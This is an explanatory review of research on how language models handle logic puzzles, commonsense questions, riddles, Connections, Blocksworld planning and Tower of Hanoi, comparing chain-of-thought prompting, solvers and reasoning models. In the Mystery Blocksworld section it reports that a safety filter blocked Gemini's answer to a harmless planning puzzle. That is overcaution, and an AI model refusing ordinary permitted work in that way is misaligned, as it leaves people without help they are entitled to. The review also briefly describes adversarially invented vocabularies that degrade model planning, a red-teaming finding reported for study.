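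The method that Skaisgiris and colleagues developed turns the puzzle into an exact-cover problem. The solver receives a list of items and a list of options that each cover some of them, and must choose options that together cover every item exactly once. The clue that the tea drinker and the fish are in the same house becomes an item with three options, one for each house. The solver must choose one that fits its choices for the other clues.

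The model translates each clue by calling one of a set of ready-made functions. If the solver finds no solution, it returns feedback that the translation is too strict. If it finds several, it returns feedback that the translation is too loose, because a proper zebra puzzle has only one solution. With Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, the method solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic on the first attempt, and the feedback didn't raise that score.

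Feedback helped more on a new set of 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes, where it raised the share solved with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 75.3% to 84.8%. The model used by itself reached its limit of about 30,000 tokens on every puzzle without giving an answer.

A single solution doesn't guarantee that the model translated the clues correctly. If it translated clue 3 of the example as "Ben lives directly to the right of Ana", the solver would still find exactly one solution, with Cleo in house 1 and Ben in house 3, and the method would accept this wrong table.

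### What a solver's success shows

Giadikiaroglou and colleagues argue that these methods test a model's ability to encode a puzzle rather than solve it. This is largely right, because only the solver combines the clues. The model translates each clue more or less separately, so the size of the grid matters much less. Devstral's accuracy with the solver was between 96.5% and 99.6% in every size class of ZebraLogic.

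The results help explain why models fail without a solver. On ZebraLogic puzzles with more than 10 billion assignments, the ordinary Qwen3 model solved 6.5% by itself and 88.5% with the exact-cover solver and feedback. It must therefore have interpreted most of the clues correctly in many puzzles it couldn't solve alone. The limit of 4,096 tokens may have lowered its score without the solver, but the comparison still suggests that combining the clues was the main difficulty.

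Translation is also in-context learning, since a model must apply a notation to new clues after seeing only a few examples. But people designed the notation, the stages and, in the exact-cover method, a function for each type of clue. A model that translates well with this help might not be able to find a suitable representation for an unfamiliar puzzle.

People may also have to supply facts that a puzzle leaves out. Ishay and colleagues tried their method on the Jobs Puzzle, in which the solver must work out which of eight jobs each of four people holds. One clue is that Pete has no education past the ninth grade, which helps only if the solver knows which jobs require more schooling. The researchers rewrote the clue to name those jobs and added that Roberta and Thelma are female and Steve and Pete are male. Even then, GPT-3 translated one clue wrongly, and the program gave the correct solution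 only after the researchers fixed the translation.

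## Commonsense questions and riddles

Ishay and colleagues had to add facts missing from the clues to make the Jobs Puzzle solvable. In commonsense questions and riddles, the model has to supply such facts itself.

Wei and colleagues wrote a demonstration for the question "Would a pear sink in water?" Its steps state that the density of a pear is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter, which is less than that of water, and conclude that a pear would float. The question doesn't mention density, so a solver has to realize that density matters, recall a figure, and compare it with the density of water. A reader can check each line of a coin puzzle's solution against the puzzle itself, but needs an outside source to check the figure of 0.6. A model that recalled 1.6 instead could compare the densities correctly and still answer that the pear sinks.

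### What the steps added in 2022

The pear question illustrates StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 540B answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier system. These figures come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much the steps helped. But Wei and colleagues also found that PaLM did better with steps than when it answered directly.

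A second test was to judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as one in which João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. The steps are that Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football, so the sentence is implausible. PaLM 540B scored 95.4% with steps, while a sports enthusiast working without help scored 84%. The enthusiast couldn't look up unfamiliar names, so part of PaLM's lead probably came from broader knowledge of athletes.

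On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, reasoning steps barely improved accuracy. In one demonstration, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a desert, a roadblock and "populated areas". The steps say that the answer must be a place with a lot of people, which mostly repeats the question. Steps helped more with calculating dates and turning a request into a sequence of actions for a robot, because both tasks require more work after the facts are known.

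### Mathematics, logic and everything else

These results suggested that the benefit depends on the kind of question. Sprague, Yin and colleagues tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) by reviewing earlier research and running their own experiments. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it.

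Even that small difference may overstate the benefit, because writing out reasoning steps uses more computation than answering directly. Some of the apparent exceptions also turned out to involve calculation. For example, solving a BIG-Bench task about navigation mostly means counting steps in each direction, although it looks like a test of spatial sense.

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues gave 14 models questions from 20 datasets, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, while CommonsenseQA and several similar datasets showed little or no difference. Adding demonstrations hardly changed which tasks benefited. Of 182 comparisons on knowledge, commonsense and less formal reasoning, 59 showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor. As much as 95% of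 the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

StrategyQA was an exception, with significant gains for 10 of the 14 models. Its creators designed the questions so that breaking them into parts would help, so the gains fit the pattern in the 2022 results.

To find out why calculation matters, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For math problems, a model first wrote a short program as its plan. Then the model stated the result immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. For most models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement over direct answering. Working through the program step by step contributed more, and running it in the interpreter usually gave the best results.

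Chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with keeping track of intermediate results, and many commonsense questions have none. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and a solver who thinks of it has nothing left to work out.

Asking for steps has also become less useful because many models now write them anyway. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of asking for steps, rather than of the steps themselves, on graduate-level science questions. The request slightly improved the average performance of models without special reasoning training, but it also caused mistakes on some questions they otherwise answered correctly. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

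### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this to look for tasks where chain-of-thought prompting might fail. They chose six tasks from psychology on which deliberation harms people, and predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would harm models on the three where the cause seemed likely to apply to models too.

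In the first task, a solver sees strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar and judges whether new strings follow it. In the second, the solver recognizes the same person's face in different pictures. In the third, the solver learns which of two classes each of ten vehicles belongs to by going through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess.

| Task | Model | Direct answering | With steps |
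|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grammar, accuracy | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Faces, accuracy | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Faces, accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles, passes through the list | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Vehicles, passes through the list | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |

Training a model to reason didn't remove the problem. On the hidden-grammar task, an early version of OpenAI's o1 scored up to 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering without intermediate steps.

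The vehicle task shows most clearly what goes wrong. One feature of the vehicles predicts the class correctly 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a unique color, so a solver can get a perfect score by remembering which color goes with which class. The prompt included all earlier guesses and feedback. GPT-4o labeled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass when it answered directly, but stalled at about eight out of ten when it reasoned in steps. A solver would get the same score by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. Liu and colleagues think the steps pushed the model toward such rules.

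The researchers found no consistent harm from reasoning steps on the other three tasks. One task was choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of their features. People who deliberate do badly at this because they can't remember everything, but a model has the whole list in its prompt. When one apartment was clearly better, reasoning steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. On a test of whether two statements contradict each other, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences. Because the researchers looked for tasks where reasoning steps do harm, their results don't indicate how common such tasks are.

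### Riddles and lateral thinking

*I have five fingers, but I am not alive. What am I?* To answer "a glove", a solver has to connect two ordinary facts that people rarely mention together. *RiddleSense* (2021) collected 5,700 riddle questions of this kind. People got 91.33% right, compared with 68.80% for the best language model of the time. These experiments predate chain-of-thought prompting, and the models were fine-tuned for such questions rather than given demonstrations in a prompt.

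Some puzzles are harder because ordinary associations lead away from the answer. In *BRAINTEASER*, Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. This is possible because his horse is named Wednesday. They call this lateral thinking, because the solver has to drop an assumption instead of reasoning forward from it.

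The cowboy puzzle rests on several premises, some stated and some assumed, and only the assumption that Wednesday is a day of the week causes the contradiction. The researchers wrote the wrong options by changing the other premises. In one, the cowboy stays in bed for two days, and in another, Friday and Saturday are holidays. Neither explains how he could leave on Wednesday. The fourth option is always "none of the above".

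BRAINTEASER also has word puzzles, which depend on spelling rather than meaning. For example, the answer to "Which cheese is made backwards?" is Edam. People scored about 92% on both kinds of puzzle. ChatGPT scored 63% on the sentence puzzles and 53% on the word puzzles, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Those scores came from prompts without demonstrations. In a separate test of ChatGPT and FlanT5, adding up to eight demonstrations had no clear effect on the sentence puzzles and helped slightly with the word puzzles. A demonstration can show that letters matter, which helps with the next word puzzle. But the horse's name doesn't help explain how a driver with broken headlights sees a black dog on an unlit road (the answer is that it was daytime).

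Training worked better than demonstrations. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024) describes a contest entry that used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on such puzzles. It scored 85.4% on the word puzzles, compared with 53.5% for ChatGPT and 91.7% for people.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that models now do significantly better than adults on genuine riddles, though people still do better on altered ones. Genuine riddles are all over the web, so the models' high scores may partly reflect memorization.

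Detective puzzles require commonsense, but the solver also has to pick out the relevant facts from a long story and combine them. *Go Beyond The Obvious* (Gu et al., 2023) presents 1,200 of these puzzles and reports that people did far better on them than the language models of the time. GPT-4 did best when prompted to ask itself questions about the story, but it still scored below the lowest-scoring person.

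Reasoning in steps can help when a mystery has a clear rule. Sprague and colleagues tested models on murder mysteries in which the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. A model still needs common sense to decide what counts as a motive, but it can then check each suspect against the same three conditions. Steps brought moderate gains on these mysteries, unlike on most commonsense questions.

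### Connections

The *New York Times* game Connections gives the player 16 words to sort into four groups of four. One puzzle includes "likes", "followers", "shares" and "insults", which look like a group about social media. But as Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, explain, each is needed elsewhere:

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Conformists | followers, lemmings, puppets, sheep |
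| Company ownership offers | equity, options, shares, stocks |
| US cities | Billings, Buffalo, Mobile, Phoenix |
| What "digs" might mean | apartment, insults, likes, shovels |

Sixteen words can form

$$\frac{16!}{(4!)^4 \times 4!} = 2{,}627{,}625$$

different sets of four groups, so random guessing is hopeless. A solver has to recall what the words have in common, but also check that taking four words for one group leaves three workable groups behind.

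Todd, Merino and colleagues (2024), in *Missed Connections*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 250 puzzles. In the standard version, the model guessed one group at a time and was told whether the guess was right, wrong or off by one word. It solved 29.2% of the puzzles with a basic prompt and 38.9% when asked to name a group and justify the four words before answering. In a harder version, it had to submit all four groups together and was told only whether the whole solution was correct. Asking for these steps didn't help there, as the model solved 23.5% of the puzzles with them and 25.6% without them. The game first appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

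The order of a puzzle's words can affect the results much more than the prompt does. In an earlier test, a version of GPT-3.5 had a reported success rate of 65%. When Todd and colleagues repeated the test with the words in random order, the model solved 3.33% of the puzzles. They got 65% again only when they listed the words group by group, which revealed the solution.

Samadarshi and colleagues gave models a single attempt at each puzzle, with a prompt that included three solved games and asked for reasoning. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 18% of 438 games. On a sample of 50 games, regular players solved over 60% and Claude solved 20%. On another sample, beginners did about as well as Claude, finding an average of 1.37 groups per game to Claude's 1.52. All the prompts included the solved games, so the results don't show how those examples affected performance.

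*NYT-Connections* (Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami, 2024) reports a similar gap on medium-difficulty puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11% with a single attempt, while three people averaged 39.3%. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor self-consistency reliably helped GPT-4 when it had several attempts and hints, and a plain prompt often did better than both on harder puzzles. A misleading group such as the one about social media probably leads many chains to the same mistake, which a vote can't correct.

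None of these are reasoning models, so their scores are a poor guide to how models do on Connections in late 2026.

### Three explanations for the smaller gains

Chain of thought may help little on commonsense questions because they need few sequential steps. The results for planning and calculation support this, as does the contrast between StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA. But the number of steps can't be the only factor, because Sprague and colleagues also tested MuSiQue, whose questions each require linking several facts, and found no overall gain. A model may be able to look up one fact and use it to find the next without writing anything down. Swapping balls among three people takes about as many steps, but each swap changes an arrangement that the model has to keep track of.

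A second possibility is that the model lacks a fact it needs. A model can't derive the density of a pear from the question, so writing more won't help if it never learned that fact. This must explain some failures, but BRAINTEASER provides evidence that it isn't the main problem with lateral thinking. Jiang and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. The ordinary version scored 43.4% on the sentence puzzles. A version with extra training on commonsense knowledge scored 39.1%, and one trained by a related method scored only 10.9%. A model that merely lacked knowledge should score close to the 24.4% expected from guessing. A score as low as 10.9% suggests that the model's associations led it to the wrong options. The extra training helped with the word puzzles, though, perhaps because it taught the model about synonyms.

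Connections puzzles provide further evidence that models often have the necessary knowledge. Models did better on groups that require facts about the world than on those that combine the form and meaning of words. One of the harder groups was "book", "gram", "in" and "tube", which are the ends of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. All four names certainly appear in a large language model's training data, but to solve the group, the model also has to try completing the words.

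The third explanation is that writing steps commits a model to the obvious reading. Once the first line of a chain treats Wednesday as a day, every later line builds on that. Of the three, only this explanation predicts that steps can make answers worse, and the vehicle task fits it well. But harm alone doesn't prove it, because harm can have other causes. On the face task, Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to language being too coarse to describe what distinguishes one face from another.

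Writing out steps can also help a model avoid a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a pen and a notebook cost $5 together, and the notebook costs $4 more than the pen. The pen costs 50 cents. Many people would first think of $1, but then the notebook would cost $5 and the total would be $6. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on trick questions like this and found that written steps helped them avoid the tempting answer. ChatGPT models still solved most of the questions when the prompt demanded the shortest possible answer.

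Steps seem to help when something exposes the mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a rejected guess. In Connections, when GPT-4 Turbo's first guess was wrong, it went on to solve 2.4% of puzzles without steps and 14.4% with them. Without steps, it often used up its remaining guesses on one group that was nearly right. The two sets of puzzles differed, but the improvement suggests that steps don't always lock a model into a mistake. The benefit disappeared in a version of the game that gave almost no feedback. The dates in the cowboy riddle do expose a contradiction, but working through them again doesn't suggest that Wednesday is the horse's name.

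Reasoning models can also abandon a correct first answer after thinking longer, an error that commitment to the first reading can't explain. *BrainBench* (2026) tested recent models on commonsense trick questions and found this error on some questions about everyday physics, but longer thinking helped when a model had first taken a remark too literally and needed to consider the social situation.

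*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports similar failures on questions about what other people know or believe. Models gave more wrong answers when their chains of thought were longer. The extra reasoning was probably part of the cause, and not just a sign of harder questions, because limiting the length of the chains reduced the failures. Models also tended to start from the answer options and look for reasons to justify one. They were less easily misled by wrong options when they were made to reason first and compare their result with the options afterward.

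## Stacking blocks from worked plans

One simple procedure solves every block-stacking puzzle, whereas no known procedure solves riddles in general. A model shown a demonstration of the block-stacking procedure might learn it and apply it to a stack of any height. Or the model might learn a template, which is text to copy with new block names filled in, and which works only when the new puzzle closely resembles the demonstration.

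Blocksworld is a classic test for planning programs. It has some blocks, a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, but it can't move a block that has another on top. The solver lists the actions that turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement. For example, a problem might start with C on A and B on the table, with the goal of having A on B and B on C.

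| Action | Arrangement afterward |
|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2. Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3. Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4. Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5. Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6. Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

A solver who began by putting A on B would have to undo that move, because B can't move onto C with A on top. Taking every stack apart and then rebuilding from the bottom avoids this problem. It works from any starting arrangement and takes at most twice as many actions as the shortest plan.

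### Five prompts, from general to specific

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested what GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could learn from worked plans. They compared five chain-of-thought prompts:

1. The most general adds only "Let's think step by step".
2. The "progression proof" has two worked plans. For each action, it lists where the blocks are before and after, and explains why the rules allow the action. The format would suit any planning problem.
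3. The "universal algorithm" has two demonstrations of taking the stacks apart and rebuilding them, which would solve any Blocksworld problem.
4. The stacking prompt covers only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and must form a single stack. Its demonstrations build stacks of two and three blocks.
5. The most specific prompt covers only stacks in alphabetical order.

The researchers then compared prompts on 261 stacking problems with 3 to 20 blocks. These problems are easy because the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. This takes 2(*n* − 1) actions for *n* blocks, or 38 for a stack of 20. A program checked that every action was legal and that the plan reached the goal.

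| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Blocksworld plans without reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking plans without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

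With the stacking prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 59.3%. But under every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the demonstrations. This happened even with alphabetical stacks, where a model only has to add the next letter each time. An ordinary planning program solved every problem.

Self-consistency with five chains per problem didn't help much either. With the stacking prompt, it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score to 24.5% and raised Claude's slightly to 26.4%. For most problems, the five chains produced five different plans, so there was no majority.

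In a separate test, Stechly and colleagues tried each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for, and only the narrowest prompts helped much. They concluded that the models match patterns instead of learning a general procedure, so a user has to write a new prompt for each narrow class of problem.

### How well the broader prompt did

The scores on the 261 problems only partly support this conclusion. Stechly and colleagues write that only the most specific prompt came near GPT-4's improvement to 59.3%. But the universal algorithm prompt raised GPT-4's score to 51.3%, about 86% of that gain. With Claude 3 Opus, the universal algorithm prompt scored more than 12 points higher than the stacking prompt.

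The large jump in GPT-4's scores is between the progression proof and the universal algorithm. The progression proof shows why each action is legal but not why it is a good choice. The universal algorithm and the stacking prompt both show how to choose the next action. On these problems, showing a method therefore mattered much more than restricting the demonstrations to one class.

The model also had to apply the universal algorithm prompt to problems that looked different from the demonstrations. The demonstrations begin by taking stacks apart, but in the test problems every block started on the table. A model that copied the demonstrations rigidly would have tried to unstack blocks that weren't stacked.

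However, this doesn't amount to learning a general procedure. The second half of the universal algorithm repeats the stacking prompt almost word for word, so GPT-4 mainly had to skip the first half. The universal algorithm's demonstrations also build stacks of three and four blocks, one taller than those in the stacking prompt, which may have helped. The prompt helped little with problems that also required taking stacks apart.

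The drop on taller stacks is the better evidence for the researchers' view, but accumulating errors could also cause it. A model that got each action right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 38-action plan only about 14% of the time. An experimenter has to look at the individual steps to tell a wrong procedure from a correct one carried out with mistakes.

### Longer coin flips, letters and sums

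Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo on longer versions of three simpler puzzles. Written steps kept working only on coin flips. When the demonstrations involved up to three people, the model made no mistakes on puzzles with four or fewer, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until the puzzle had 31 people.

GPT-4 Turbo could evidently already count flips, so the demonstrations probably contributed little to its success. On puzzles with 1 to 28 people, it scored 98.9% with the demonstrations and 95.7% with only "Let's think step by step". It still scored 96.8% when the demonstrations were deliberately incorrect.

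The pattern was similar for last letters, but the scores were much lower. Over lists of 1 to 20 words, the model got 51.1% right with demonstrations and 52.5% without. Accuracy on long lists fell to the level of direct answering. The answers often contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned from the prompt what an answer looks like rather than a method for finding one.

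Less familiar versions of the task are a better test of what models learn from the demonstrations. One version requires the last vowel of each word. Another requires the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on. Demonstrations that included steps raised accuracy from 5.8% to 27.0% on the first version and from 1.8% to 26.0% on the second, so they helped, but most answers were still wrong.

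The third puzzle was to simplify nested sums such as 8 / (6 − (1 + (3))), where 1 + 3 = 4, then 6 − 4 = 2, and 8 / 2 = 4. Every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 calculations are possible. Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, got all 118 right when asked them one at a time. But GPT-4 Turbo, when shown demonstrations, solved only 50.4% of sums with up to 29 operations. A reminder that every result would be a single digit raised this to 69.3%.

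The researchers argue that the model must have failed to learn the procedure, and that accumulating errors can't be the cause because it never got a calculation wrong. But each step also requires the model to find the innermost brackets and copy out the rest of the expression correctly, and the test of 118 calculations didn't measure either skill.

### Demonstrations that spell out every rule

In an earlier experiment, demonstrations carried over to much longer problems when they contained enough detail. Hattie Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) developed algorithmic prompting in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* and tested it on code-davinci-002, a weaker model than GPT-4.

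An ordinary worked example can fit more than one rule. In 182 + 376, the right-hand column (2 + 6) carries 0 and the middle column (8 + 7) carries 1. A model could infer that a column carries 1 when its sum is above 9, that the middle column always carries, or that a column carries when one digit is odd and the other even. All three rules fit the example, much as several rules can fit the grids in an ARC puzzle.

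An algorithmic prompt states the rule each time it applies. In simplified form, the steps look like this:

```
Left to add: 1 8 2 and 3 7 6. Last digits: 2 and 6. Carry: 0.
2 + 6 + 0 = 8. This is below 10, so write 8 and carry 0.
Left to add: 1 8 and 3 7. Last digits: 8 and 7. Carry: 0.
8 + 7 + 0 = 15. This is 10 or more, so write 5 and carry 1.
Left to add: 1 and 3. Last digits: 1 and 3. Carry: 1.
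1 + 3 + 1 = 5. This is below 10, so write 5 and carry 0.
Answer: 5 5 8
```

Repeating the list of remaining digits lets the model always take the last digit of the latest list. Without the lists, it would have to find the third digit from the right, then the fourth, and so on, in numbers longer than any in the demonstrations. Accuracy on long sums dropped noticeably when the researchers removed either the lists or the explicit calculation of the carry.

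| Task | Longest demonstration | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 items | 20 items | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The lengths for the first three tasks are the lengths of the answers. Parity is the coin puzzle written as a list of zeros and ones, and its 50.0% is the score for guessing. With two demonstrations, the model still got about 80% of 30-item lists right. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the chain-of-thought prompts used steps generated by the model rather than steps carefully written by a person.

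Code-davinci-002's training data certainly included addition, so the prompt might only have triggered a procedure the model had already learned. To check, the researchers put mistakes into the calculations in the demonstrations. Accuracy fell slightly when only some of the steps contained a mistake, and to almost zero when every step did. A model that relied on its own knowledge of addition would have ignored the mistakes, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the incorrect coin-flip demonstrations. Code-davinci-002 followed the prompt instead, which is strong evidence that it had learned the steps from the demonstrations.

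Replacing the word "Max" in the prompt with "Min" lowered accuracy a lot, even though the demonstrations still showed what to do, so the model didn't learn from the symbols alone.

The remaining mistakes also suggest why GPT-4 Turbo failed at long nested sums. Hattie Zhou and colleagues found that their model always added two digits correctly but sometimes miscopied the list of remaining digits. Most mistakes came early, when that list was longest. So a model can have the right procedure and do every calculation correctly, yet still become less accurate on longer problems.

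None of the five Blocksworld prompts that Stechly and colleagues tested both keeps track of the blocks and gives a way to choose the next action. The progression proof restates the whole arrangement after each action but gives no way to choose the next one. The universal algorithm and the stacking prompt give a way to choose but don't list which blocks are still on the table, so the model has to search the goal and its own earlier text for the next block. GPT-4 might have done better on tall stacks with a prompt that did both.

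Such detail has drawbacks. Addition stopped at 19 digits because longer sums did not fit in the model's 8,000-token context. Mixing the addition steps into demonstrations of math word problems also made the model worse at working out what to add. And the user has to know the full procedure already, which supports Stechly and colleagues' point about human labor, even though the results contradict their claim about what models can learn.

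### Reasoning models and disguised blocks

Stechly and colleagues tested models that needed help to plan at all, but reasoning models changed this within months. *PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning tests that includes Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. It also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) gives examples in which picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". Attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for a clear block, a block on the table and an empty hand. Google's safety filter blocked a response from Gemini 1.5 Pro to one of these puzzles, rating it a medium risk for dangerous content.

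A planning program isn't affected by the change of words, and neither is a solver who reasons only from the stated rules. A third version uses random strings of letters instead of misleading words. The benchmark's leaderboard, *LLMs and Planning*, lists these scores for prompts without demonstrations:

| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0% | not listed |
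| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | not listed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not listed |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview nearly solved the ordinary version in 2024 and was the first model on the list to make real progress on the disguised ones. Its accuracy still fell when the words were unfamiliar or the problems were larger. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved only about 24% of 110 larger problems. R1 later solved 53.6% of them.

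Disguised names were still difficult for models that weren't trained to reason at length. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 with chain-of-thought prompting solved 92% of ordinary problems but 18% of disguised ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on both, though it typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised problem.

More recent scores on Mystery Blocksworld vary widely. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash without outside tools, but 33.3% for GPT-5.4. The low score may come from the settings rather than the model, since the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged far higher than GPT-5.4 across the four PlanBench tasks in the same experiments. A language model graded the answers, and the scores it gave the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by six points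 between runs.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a harder and more careful test. They generated new problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and used a program to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 31 when random strings replaced the names. The best of three leading planning programs solved 29 within its 30-minute limit. GPT-5 dropped from 21 to 12 when the names changed, and R1 dropped from 19 to 3.

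The two demonstrations in this test's prompts came from other kinds of planning problem, so they couldn't have taught the models how to stack blocks. In its chains of thought, Gemini often unstacked everything and then rebuilt, the same method as in the universal algorithm prompt. The model doesn't seem to be limited to this method, because *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were close to the shortest possible.

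Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recalled the method from its training, since it consistently recognized Blocksworld behind the random strings from the structure of the rules alone. But it did almost as well on four types of problem that Corrêa and colleagues found it didn't recognize. With random strings, it lost only 7 of the 141 problems of these types that it had solved with ordinary names.

Deliberately chosen words can still mislead reasoning models. Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, describes a system that uses a language model to invent new disguises for planning problems. These disguises lowered planning performance by 70% or more in some cases, even though the models still showed some understanding of the rules.

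These results overturn the broader belief that language models can't plan, but they neither confirm nor refute Stechly and colleagues' claim about whether GPT-4 and its contemporaries could learn a procedure from demonstrations in a prompt, because a model that already has the procedure doesn't need to learn it. Even a reasoning model might fail to carry out a procedure given in its prompt. Researchers at Apple tested this in 2025 by supplying an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi.

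## Tower of Hanoi and river crossing

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the shortest solution takes seven moves:

| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
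| 1. Disk 1 to C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 to B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4. Disk 3 to C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The largest disk can't move to peg C until all the others are on peg B. So the solver moves the smaller disks to B, moves the largest to C, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, which makes the method recursive. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then

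$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad M(1) = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

River crossing puzzles have much shorter solutions than Tower of Hanoi, but the next step is harder to find. In one version, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds two people, two pairs can cross in five trips. The first pair crosses, and its agent brings the boat back. Both agents then cross, the second pair's agent returns, and the second pair crosses together. Three pairs need 11 trips with the same boat.

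### Four puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, block stacking and Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers and *n* blue checkers face each other in a row, separated by one empty space, and the two colors must swap places. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping over one checker of the other color into it. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers of each color.

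The researchers compared models that write long chains of thought (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and DeepSeek R1) with counterparts that don't (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and DeepSeek V3). They collected 25 answers from each model at each size of each puzzle, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and used a program to check every move. The Tower of Hanoi prompt included one demonstration, which listed the seven moves for three disks without explaining the method.

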